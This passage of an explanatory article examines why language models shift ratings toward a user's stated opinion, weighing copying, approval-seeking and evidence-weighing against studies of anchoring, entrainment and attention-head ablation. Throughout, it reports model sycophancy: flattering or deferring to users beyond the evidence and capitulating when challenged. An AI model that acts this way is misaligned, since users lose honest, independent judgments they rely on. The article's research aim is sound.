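# How to Tell Anchoring from Learned Flattery in Language Model Judgments

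## Why a model might side with the user's earlier choice

Large language models often shift their answers toward an opinion the user has already stated. Researchers call this sycophancy when the shift is larger than the evidence warrants. Suppose a manager rates a job applicant's essay 7 out of 10 and asks a model for its own rating. The model answers 5 if the prompt contains only the essay, but 6.5 if the prompt also mentions the manager's 7.

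The essay is the same both times, so the extra point and a half must come from the 7, which could raise the score in at least three ways.

One possible reason is *copying*. The prompt contains the figure 7, and language models give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt, regardless of who wrote them or why. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency, which they named contextual entrainment, and found it even for single random words. If copying is the whole explanation, the manager's authority and feelings are irrelevant, and an unrelated 7 elsewhere in the prompt would have had much the same effect.

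Another possible reason is *approval-seeking*, a learned tendency to give the answer the user would like. Developers train assistants partly on human judgments of which answers are better. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training makes agreement more likely. The term does not imply that the model wants anything.

The third is *evidence-weighing*, which means moving toward a stated opinion because its source may be right. The manager has read the essay, and perhaps hundreds of others. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. A human colleague who had settled on a 5 and then heard about the 7 might reread the essay and go up to 6 without flattering anyone. However, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy on factual questions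 is largely ordinary updating in which the model gives the user's word too much weight.

### What the word "sycophancy" covers

In everyday English, a sycophant flatters people to get something from them. The word therefore implies a motive, and much of the research literature uses it that way. Shapira and colleagues note that researchers usually see a model's deference to false beliefs as an attempt to win the user's approval.

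Here sycophancy means the behaviour of agreeing with or praising a user more than the evidence warrants, whatever the cause. Copying can produce it, and so can trusting the manager too much when weighing evidence. The claim that a model is sycophantic because it seeks approval is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing. The 6.5 might not be sycophantic at all. If this manager's ratings have long predicted who does well in the job, 6.5 may be a better answer than 5. Deciding whether it is better requires a standard for how far the manager's 7 should move the model's rating.

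The word may also cover several separate things. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deference on factual questions shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or with validating a user's moral views. This makes it harder to apply many of the best-controlled experiments to the essay example, because they use multiple-choice questions with known answers and the example is about the quality of a piece of work. A result from one setting is a reason to look for the same result in the other, but little evidence that it holds there.

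### Anchoring in people

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar pull in people. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman used the term *anchoring* for this pull of a judgment toward a value seen beforehand, even an uninformative one.

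Expertise offers little protection against anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study of trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. The judges considered a rape case and a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. Those given the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, although the "prosecutor" making it was a computer science student.

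Psychologists have long disagreed about why people anchor. Tversky and Kahneman proposed *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too early. Mussweiler and Strack proposed *selective accessibility*. On their account, a person asked whether the figure is above or below 65% searches memory for reasons why it might be 65%, and those reasons are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate. They found that people who had just compared the price of an average German car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW". Two other accounts resemble explanations proposed for language models. Numeric priming holds that the number stays in mind, which is similar to copying. Conversational inference holds that people assume the questioner mentioned the number for a reason, which is similar to weighing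 evidence. None of the four resembles approval-seeking, because people anchor even on a number from a spun wheel, when there is no opinion to flatter.

Recent work has not settled what causes anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up nearer the anchor. They found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants, and they recommend discarding the current version of the model. They regard selective accessibility as already falsified. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, also preregistered, with 1,968 participants, found results that fit adjustment and a noise-based account better than selective accessibility. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations.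 But it found smaller or null effects for random numbers and for numbers left over from an unrelated task, so the famous wheel result looks less secure.

So saying that a model "anchors" on the manager's 7 doesn't identify the mechanism. Mussweiler and colleagues make the same complaint about the term when it is applied to people, because it describes the direction of an influence without explaining it. Researchers have not agreed on a mechanism in humans, and even an agreed one might not apply to models. Models learn from text that people wrote, including anchored estimates, so a model could reproduce the pattern without going through anything like the human process. Niu and colleagues explicitly decline to link contextual entrainment to human cognition.

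Some evidence also suggests that people and models respond differently to the source of an anchor. Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, told some of their 144 students that the comparison values were random and others that the values came from an expert. Anchoring was about equally strong in both groups. By contrast, the four commercial models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it is a reason not to assume that the human result applies to models. The manager's 7 also differs from a number on a wheel because it is a person's considered opinion, and that person will read the reply.

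### How a model arrives at a rating

A language model predicts the next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a digit. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the prompt ends with "Rating:", the model's immediate judgment of the essay is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible ratings.

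Developers first train a model only to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. The result is a *base model*, which continues documents and which nobody has yet rewarded for being helpful or agreeable. Prediction alone could plausibly teach it both to copy and to weigh evidence. A word that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear again, so copying helps the model predict. Documents also tend to confirm claims from some kinds of source more often than claims from others, so distinguishing a professor from a passer-by can help too.

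*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example conversations. *Preference optimization* generally follows. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which then scores the assistant's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Preference optimization is the most natural place for a model to learn approval-seeking, though SFT could teach something similar if the assistants in the example conversations give in whenever a user complains.

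Researchers who can read a model's probabilities have a finer instrument than the rating it prints. Suppose the manager allows only two grades, 5 and 7. Without the manager's opinion, the model puts 90% on the 5 and 10% on the 7, which is odds of 9 to 1. With the opinion in the prompt, it puts 25% on the 5 and 75% on the 7, or 1 to 3. (Averaged over many runs, that second split gives a rating of 6.5.) The *log-odds* are the logarithms of these ratios, and their difference measures how far the opinion moved the model:

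log(0.90 / 0.10) − log(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 2.2 − (−1.1) = 3.3

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) call this difference the *push* in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They use *firmness* for the initial lead of the model's own answer, which is 2.2 here.

The distinction matters because a printed answer changes only when the push exceeds the lead. Take a second, clearly worse essay, for which the model puts 99% on the 5. A push of 3.3 still leaves the 5 ahead, at about 79%. A researcher who counted changed answers would record an effect on one essay and none on the other, even though the manager's opinion pushed equally hard on both. Real models behave roughly this way. Yao and colleagues found that the push from a user's "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold.

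Other studies look inside the network. Information moves between positions in a text through components called *attention heads*. Each layer has several, and each head takes information from earlier words and adds it to what the network is computing at the current position. For the manager's 7 to affect the rating, some heads have to carry information about it forward to the position where the model produces the rating.

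*Ablation* tests which components contribute to an effect. A researcher switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and runs the same prompt again. Niu and colleagues did this to study distraction. Placing the single word "Asia" before a sentence asking which continent Greece is on is enough to distract Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Niu and colleagues linked the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. With those heads off, models answered much as they would have without the distracting text. An experiment like this is better evidence of how the earlier text affects the answer than of why, because copying the 7, pleasing the manager and weighing the manager's opinion all require the 7 to influence the answer.

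### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict a rating above 5 in the original example, but their predictions differ when a researcher changes the situation. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Change to the test | Copying | Approval-seeking | Evidence-weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The value is random, and the prompt makes that plain | The rating moves toward it | No movement | No movement |
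| (b) The opinion belongs to a third party | Same movement as for the user's opinion | Little or none, unless the user seems to share the opinion | Movement grows with the third party's reliability, and an expert can outweigh the user |
| (c) The user would be pleased by disagreement | The rating still moves toward the user's value | It moves away from the user's value | It still moves toward the user's value, perhaps less if the user sounds unsure |
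| (d) The user objects without naming an alternative | The model keeps its answer, which now stands in the prompt | The model gives up its answer, even a firm one | A small retreat, mostly on loosely held answers |
| (e) A base model takes the test | Movement already present | Little or none | Present if ordinary text has taught the model which sources tend to be right |

Each of these tests has a catch.

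A random value isolates copying only if the prompt tells the model that the value is random. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) attached random low scores to texts of decent quality and gave them to eight judge models, which are language models that score or compare pieces of work. Seven of the eight marked the texts down. But the prompts presented the scores as genuine earlier ratings, so a model that weighs evidence would also have lowered its scores. Yao and colleagues include two stricter controls. In one, the speaker admits picking the option at random. The other is a *bare mention*, a sentence that names an answer without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B."

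Attributing the opinion to a third party can fail to remove the user's influence. If the manager writes that "a colleague gave this a 7" and mentions no other view, a reader may well guess that the manager has a similar opinion. Atwell and colleagues expect some sycophancy in their own third-party condition for this reason. A cleaner version has the two disagree, with the manager giving a 4 and an outside examiner a 7. Approval-seeking should then move the model's score down, while evidence-weighing should move it up if the examiner is the better judge. Shapira and colleagues ran this kind of test on factual questions, with the user and another source supporting different wrong answers.

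The case of a user who would welcome disagreement looks like the sharpest test of the five, because it is the only one in which approval-seeking predicts movement in the opposite direction from the other two explanations. But the prompt is hard to write. "I gave it a 7, but please talk me out of it" expresses doubt as well as a wish, and the doubt makes the 7 weaker evidence. In a better prompt, the manager would say that the 7 was a careful judgment but that, for unrelated reasons, a lower rating would be welcome. Some of Yao and colleagues' prompts also separate wishes from evidence, with a user who hopes that a certain answer is right but gives no reason to think so.

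Now suppose the model has already answered 5 and the manager replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply contains no new number to copy, and if anything, copying should help the model keep its answer, since its own 5 is now part of the prompt. Giving up a stated answer under an objection is *capitulation*, and approval-seeking predicts it most directly. Evidence-weighing also allows for some capitulation, because an objection is weak evidence of a mistake, but then firmly held answers should survive much better than loosely held ones. An assistant could also have learned from example conversations that a correction follows the words "are you sure?", a possibility that the table leaves out and that doesn't involve anyone's approval.

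Base models have not been trained on anyone's approval, but their training text contains many examples of people flattering their bosses. A base model that continues a dialogue between a manager and a subordinate may produce flattery because flattery is likely in that context. If a base model tends to side with the user, then preference optimization was not needed to create that tendency, but the tendency could still be imitated flattery rather than innocent copying or sensible use of evidence.

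### When causes combine

A model can have more than one of these tendencies, and researchers can try to separate them by subtraction. Suppose the model rates the essay 5 when no number appears, 5.4 after a bare mention of a 7, 5.7 after a stranger's rating of 7 and 6.5 after the manager's rating of 7. Copying would account for the first 0.4 of the increase, and treating a stranger's opinion as evidence would account for another 0.3. The remaining 0.8 would come from something about the manager, which could be approval-seeking or greater trust in a manager than in a stranger. The subtraction also assumes that the effects add together, which they may not.

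Post-training can strengthen a tendency that the base model already had. Yao and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained descendants in five families of open models. Every base model gave more weight to some sources than to others, with a professor ahead of a stranger who is nearly always wrong, but the differences were small. Post-training widened these differences several-fold in the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, while keeping the order of the main comparisons almost unchanged. The differences changed little in the Llama-3.1 family.

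An assistant that follows its user much more than its base model did may therefore do so because training amplified an existing habit of weighing sources. Human approval could still have driven that amplification. Preference optimization rewards an agreeable answer without specifying how the network should produce it, and strengthening the attention heads that already carry the user's opinion forward may be an easy way to do so. If so, a researcher who ablates those heads and finds copying and a researcher who studies the preference data and finds a reward for agreement could both be right about the same 6.5.

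## Influence from numbers and words that nobody endorses

The essay example is a cleaner test if the 7 comes from a slot machine instead of the manager, because neither seeking approval nor weighing evidence would then predict a higher rating. Researchers have run such tests with single words and with numbers, and they usually call the number tests anchoring studies. But some anchoring studies use hints that a careful reader would take seriously, and these need to be treated separately.

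### Hints that a reader might trust

In an early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) put 62 forecasting questions to three OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The questions came from a prediction game, and other researchers had already used them to study anchoring in people. One was about Sunday's temperature in Ottawa. The prompt always included a background fact, in this case that the temperature the previous Sunday was 68°F. In two of the three conditions, it also included another player's prediction, either Tom's 60°F or Sally's 76°F. Each model answered each version of each question 30 times.

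Higher hints nearly always went with higher answers. Lou and Sun counted 11 exceptions in 162 comparisons, nine of them from GPT-3.5. They also computed an *anchoring index*, which divides the gap between the answers under the high and low hints by the gap between the hints. An index of 0 means the hints made no difference, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the hints. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the human players.

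The kind of hint mattered a good deal. For a question about Tesla's share price, the hints were the previous Tuesday's low and high, which were $17.55 apart, and GPT-4's average answers differed by only $4.20. Tom's and Sally's predictions were 16 degrees apart, and GPT-4's answers differed by almost 13 degrees. Lou and Sun call such predictions "expert" hints. But a model that weighs evidence would also follow an expert, especially when its only other information about the day is last week's weather. A recent share price is also evidence about next week's price.

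Lou and Sun label eight of the questions "irrelevant" because of their background facts, but the anchors on those questions were still informative. For a question about votes on an internet post, the background fact was the forum's number of subscribers, while the anchors were the lowest and highest votes on the forum's last ten posts. The study is good evidence that these models followed hints, but it has little bearing on whether they would follow worthless ones.

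### Numbers from wheels, slot machines and dice

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, went back to the wheel of fortune. The prompts state that a spinner stopped at 10 or 65, ask whether the share of, say, Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that, and then ask for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo did not collect printed answers. The study takes the model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100%, rescales these 101 probabilities to add up to one, and computes their average:

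expected answer = 0 × p(0%) + 1 × p(1%) + … + 100 × p(100%)

The anchoring effect is the expected answer under the high number minus the expected answer under the low one. Across six small open models and ten versions of the question, most effects were positive. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median effect across models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 points for Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who answered a single question. Gemma-2B and Falcon-RW-1B shifted a lot, while GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and Phi-2 shifted less. Llama-2-7B was the most erratic and sometimes shifted in the opposite direction to the anchors. Valencia-Clavijo did not test instruction-tuned models, so training on human approval is an unlikely explanation for the effect.

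Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the number itself contributes to each answer. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number. There are eight ways to include or omit the other three parts. For each of them, Valencia-Clavijo measured how much adding the number changed an answer's log-probability, and averaged the eight changes. The result is a *Banzhaf value*, a measure that John Banzhaf proposed for voting power. This value often didn't match the model's behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimate even as the number's average contribution fell.

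One likely reason is that the study averages these contributions over all 101 answers. If an anchor of 65 makes the answer "60%" more likely and "10%" less likely, the estimate rises, but the two changes can cancel in the average. The study's overall ranking combines behaviour with this attribution measure, and it is a poor guide to which models anchor most because it places Falcon-RW-1B fifth of six despite that model's large shifts.

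Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared two kinds of anchor in eleven models. On 60 questions, each model was first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway. Another 40 questions followed an unrelated sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. By the study's criteria, GPT-4o anchored on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of the slot-machine questions. For Qwen3-235B, which reasons before answering, the rates were 33% and 5%. A reader may assume that someone who asks "higher or lower than 2,500?" chose a plausible number, which could explain some of the gap.

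Even the lower percentages may overstate the pull, because on the slot-machine questions Huang and colleagues counted any large and statistically reliable change in the answer, in either direction. A model that lowered its estimate of a pelican's weight after reading "114" would have counted as anchored.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice items with nine possible values, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. The test prompt mentioned one of the anchors in a sentence about a slot machine. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so the two prompts differed only in the number. Low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B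 and Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts ranged from about 2% to 20% of the span of possible values. The base models anchored too, so a model can pick up this tendency without post-training.

Newer models differ widely in how far a random number moves their estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 50 factual quantities, telling them that a random-number generator had produced a figure that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. On an anchoring index computed from logarithms, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, meaning its estimates moved nearly as far as the random numbers did. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average scores.

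A model that shows little anchoring on factual questions may still be anchored when it scores essays, because an essay has no true score for it to remember. A firmly held answer can hide an anchor's influence. Owusu and colleagues cite related work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not their answers were right. In Jhang's preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol already knew too many of the answers for the main test to be informative.

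In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model named Jev answered each of nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts. But sentencing, like grading, has no single correct figure, and when the prompt for a shoplifting case began with the total of two dice, changing the total changed the average sentence that Jev's answers implied.

Jhang also compared the effects of a random label and informed advice in an experiment without numerical anchors. The models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone. Marking one option as the status quo, while stating that the label was random, had mostly small effects, none of which survived the study's statistical tests. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had large effects. So these models did not respond to every mention of an option in the same way, and a test that uses advice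 as its anchor will measure more than copying.

### Prompts that try to remove the pull

Lou and Sun tried four remedies on the twelve questions with player predictions. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step (*chain of thought*), to state general principles first, to ignore the hint, or to reflect on a draft answer and correct it. None worked consistently. On the Ottawa question, GPT-4o's average answers under the two predictions were 15.3 degrees apart without a remedy. The gap was 15.9 degrees with chain of thought, 14.8 with general principles, 15.6 with the instruction to ignore the hint, and 14.9 with reflection. The instruction to ignore the hint may have been weakened by its own wording, which described the hint as an expert's answer.

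Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better, but only on some questions. On eight of the twelve, the predictions fell on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and its answer with both was close to that original answer. For Ottawa, it answered 68 degrees with no prediction and 68.5 with both. On the other four questions, its answer stayed far from the original. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 234,700 with no prediction. With one prediction at a time and step-by-step reasoning, its answers averaged about 522,600 and 381,500. With both predictions the average was 453,500, close to the midpoint of those two averages. GPT-4 seems to have settled about midway between the predictions, which helps only when they are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

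Later attempts to reduce anchoring have also had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct anchored on 35% of Huang and colleagues' questions. Telling it to think carefully barely changed the figure (37%), and supplying relevant background knowledge raised it to 51%. Having the model set out a standard for its answer and then rethink cut the figure to 25%, but this had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

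Researchers also dispute whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring. The reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' study anchored least, but they also differed from the other models in size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and found no reduction in anchoring. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering did lower anchoring slightly on all five test items, but with so few items the result fell just short of statistical significance.

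### Repeating a number and moving toward it

A model's average answer can rise because it sometimes copies the number it saw or because it adjusts its whole estimate upward. Suppose a model would estimate 30% without the wheel, and the wheel stops at 65. A model that copies 65 in 40% of runs and answers 30 in the rest has an average of 44, and so does a model that answers 44 every time. Valencia-Clavijo's 101 probabilities could distinguish these cases, but the expected answer computed from them is the same in both. Likewise, an average rating of 6.5 for the essay could come from a mixture of fives and sevens or from a rating of 6.5 every time.

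Some results look like outright repetition. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) embedded a number from 0 to 10 in each image that six models scored, and all six models' scores moved with the number. Under one of the four wordings tested, Qwen3-VL-4B completely copied an embedded 8. The wording that appealed to other people's opinions generally had the weakest effect, though still a significant one. If the scores moved mainly because the models were pleasing or trusting people, that wording should have had one of the strongest effects.

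Simple repetition explains Owusu and colleagues' experiment less well, because their models answered with a letter. Making the token "15" more likely does not by itself select option C. The network has to connect the 15 on the slot machine with the 15 in the list of options and then favour that option's letter.

Both teams also looked at where in the network anchors take effect. Huang and colleagues traced ten questions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restoring parts of its internal state one at a time and watching how the answer recovered. The anchor's influence appeared only before the middle of the network's 32 layers, and they concluded that anchoring is shallow. Owusu and colleagues also found it in the earlier layers of Llama, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so the conclusion holds for one family of models but not for anchoring in general.

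### How a network continues a repeated sequence

The best-understood form of copying involves *induction heads*, a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a prompt contains the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", a model will tend to predict "struction" next, even though it could not have learned that phrase from ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as heads that raise the probability of B after A if B followed A earlier in the text.

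*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. An early head marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of "struction" carries the information "preceded by node". When "node" appears a second time, a later head, called the induction head, attends to the position with the matching mark and makes "struction" more likely to come next. The procedure is the same for any pair of tokens.

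In the prompt "Manager's rating: 7. Your rating:", the text "rating:" appears just before both the 7 and the model's answer. An induction head would therefore favour 7 even if the first rating were for a restaurant. Rewording one of the lines may not solve this. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that these heads also make looser, "fuzzy" matches in widely used models. The heads also help models learn tasks from examples in the prompt, since ablating the 1% or 3% of heads that matched most strongly made the models worse at it.

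### Words that gain probability just by appearing

Contextual entrainment can occur without a repeated phrase. In their test with random words, Niu and colleagues put a single word such as "Promotion" before the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?" They compared the model's *logits*, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, with and without that word. Distracting words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the context could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models tested, including one that was instruction-tuned.

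Meaning still affects the size of the boost. Niu and colleagues found that false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the boost grows with model size for some kinds of context and shrinks for others. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT base models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The last column gives the factor by which the boost changes when the model is ten times larger, calculated from their fitted curves.

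| Context placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Word boosted | Boost in a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 0.47 times |
| Related: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 0.73 times |
| Irrelevant: "The water is warm." | warm | 1.23 times |
| Random: "Calculator." | Calculator | 1.65 times |

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at repeating what is in the prompt and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word is not a claim, so there is nothing to filter. The researchers saw the same split in a second model family, Pythia, but the models in both families are old and fairly small.

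In the largest Cerebras model, a random word gained 1.97 in logits, enough to multiply its odds against an unaffected word by about seven. "Calculator" is still very unlikely as an answer for Germany's capital after that boost, but a 7 is already a reasonable rating for an essay. In the two-grade example, where the 7 starts at 10%, the same boost would raise it to about 44% with no opinion involved. This calculation is only an illustration, since none of these experiments used ratings.

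Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect for whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. They tested how much including a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" in the prompt raised the average log-probability per token of the same sentence as the model's reply. On survey questions about values, this boost shrank with model size, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 at 32 billion parameters. It also shrank for true factual sentences. For false ones it rose slightly with size, which conflicts with Kukreja and colleagues' result. The two teams used different models, and Liu and Chu scored whole sentences while Kukreja and colleagues scored single words, so the conflict remains unexplained. A false statement about the subject of the question is also a poor example of neutral text, because the model may take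 it as testimony.

Liu and Chu's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models bears more directly on sycophancy. Post-training hardly changed the boost, which went from 2.42 to 2.32 in Gemma-2-9B, from 2.11 to 2.14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.67 to 1.48 in Mistral-7B. But the average loss of accuracy across the types of context tested fell from 32 to 10 percentage points in Llama, and by less in the other two models. So if an assistant sides with its user much more than its base model did, stronger copying is unlikely to be the reason, at least in these families.

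### One set of heads or many

Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind entrainment by giving each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on–off switch. They trained the switches to favour the correct word over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this turned off 36 heads. A distracting capital ranked on average about 1,757th among the model's candidate words when the prompt didn't mention it, and 38th when it did. With the 36 heads off, the mentioned capital fell back to about 1,290th. Turning these heads off lowered accuracy on spelling correction and translation by at most three percentage points.

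The set of entrainment heads varied with the type of question, from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the relation being asked about, though they noticed some overlap. If they are right, nobody could switch off copying in general, because each type of question would need a separate search for its heads.

Liu and Chu ran separate searches for 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches had selected, between 2% and 4% of each model's heads. Ablating these cut the average boost from 2.02 to 1.11, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Ablating the heads found for each individual relation almost eliminated the boost, but it also reduced accuracy without any distracting context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads.

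Zheng and Shi (2026) challenged the relation-specific view in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. Across 19 relations, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", they measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead returned when they ablated a set of heads. A score of 1 means all of it returned, and higher scores mean overcorrection. The 80 heads found by searching all the relations together scored 1.46, slightly higher than the 1.40 for sets tailored to each relation. This general set shared about 33 heads with a typical tailored set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Ablating heads that the tailored searches rarely selected had almost no effect. Tailored sets still worked best on their own relation, so Zheng and Shi describe a shared core with more specialised additions.

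That account fits all three studies better than one with a separate circuit for each relation. But Zheng and Shi's prompts repeat a whole phrase, and induction heads respond to that kind of repetition. Their core may therefore include induction heads as well as heads that respond to a single word.

All three teams searched for heads using facts and word relations, so we don't yet know whether the same heads carry a rating. A researcher could find out by running the essay prompt twice, once with a slot machine's 7 and once with the manager's, and ablating the shared heads each time. If the slot machine's influence disappeared and most of the manager's remained, copying through those heads would account for only a small part of the manager's effect.

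## Prompts that change whose opinion it is

To find out what the manager adds to the effect of a bare number, a researcher can keep the 7 in the prompt and change the words around it. The researcher can attribute the 7 to the manager, a colleague or an outside examiner. The researcher can also vary how sure the manager is of the 7, how early in the conversation the manager mentions it, and how much the manager has at stake in the reply.

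If two prompts mention the 7 equally often and in the same place, but the rating moves further under one of them, something besides copying must cause the difference. That cause can be harder to identify, because most changes that make a user seem more eager for agreement also change how much evidence the user's opinion provides.

### Subtracting the effect of repetition

A test on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, shows how to estimate the share of the effect that comes from copying. The model answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, with different texts placed before the question.

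| Text before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| The user's opinion that a certain wrong option is right | 40.7% |
| The same opinion, cut off before it names an option | 74.2% |
| An unrelated sentence that contains an option's label, such as one about a shop called "Answer A" | 56.3% |
| The same unrelated sentence with a neutral word in place of the letter | 68.3% |

A test that compared only the top two rows would put the whole loss of 34.3 points down to sycophancy. But the sentence about the shop cost 18.7 points, and it had nothing to do with science or with anyone's view of the question. With a neutral word in place of the letter it still cost 6.7 points, presumably because an odd sentence is distracting. The unfinished opinion cost only 0.8 points. The subtraction is then:

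repetition: 68.3 − 56.3 = 12.0

remainder: (74.2 − 40.7) − 12.0 = 21.5

So repetition explains about 12 of the 34 lost points. It doesn't explain the remaining 22 or so, which are usually called sycophancy. But a model would lose those points whether it trusted the user too much or sought the user's approval.

Even the figure of 12 is uncertain. "I think the answer is" resembles the prompt's closing words, "Your Answer:", more closely than a sentence about a shop does. Attention heads that copy after loose matches may respond to it more strongly, in which case the shop sentence understates copying. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that picks the named option from a confused model that picks a third option, since both answers count as wrong.

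### Whether the effects add

The subtraction assumes that repetition lowers accuracy by the same 12 points inside an opinion as it does inside a sentence about a shop. This assumption can fail. Suppose that repeating a label and endorsing it push the model equally hard, and that on 12 questions in every 100 either push alone overturns the right answer's lead, while on another 22 it takes both. Repetition alone then lowers accuracy by 12 points and the full opinion lowers it by 34, so subtracting leaves 22 points for endorsement, nearly twice as much as for repetition. If the researcher could test endorsement without repetition, it would also lower accuracy by 12 points, and the same subtraction would leave 22 for repetition.

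Measuring the log-odds on each question would solve this problem, provided that the pushes themselves add. Converting the overall accuracies to log-odds would not, because an average conceals how the leads are spread. (For Mistral, repetition's share comes to about 35% on either scale.)

The effects of the pushes may not be additive either. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) started from 1,415 cases in which one of seven open models had correctly answered a multiple-choice question in one of six African languages. A follow-up message in English then presented a wrong option as either a possible answer or the correct one, with or without asking the model to verify the question independently. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong option.

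| How the message presents the option | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| As a possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| As the correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

If the effects of the two changes simply added together, the last cell would be 47.4%, or about 48% when adding log-odds instead of percentages, but it was 67.0%. The request to verify prevented about half of the switches when the message called the option a candidate, but only a tenth when the message called it correct.

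Every version names the same wrong option, so repetition alone cannot explain why the models chose it more often when the message called it correct. Evidence-weighing could explain it, because "Correct answer: B" reads like a line from an answer key. Approval-seeking could also explain it, because a user who declares an answer correct has more reason to dislike being contradicted.

The size of the effect also depended heavily on wording. Calling the option correct added 30.4 points on average, with a range of 20.1 to 42.5 across three sets of phrases. In a separate test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, one paraphrase cut Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%. The split of 12 and 22 points came from one small model and could easily have been different with other wording.

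### The user, a beginner or a professor

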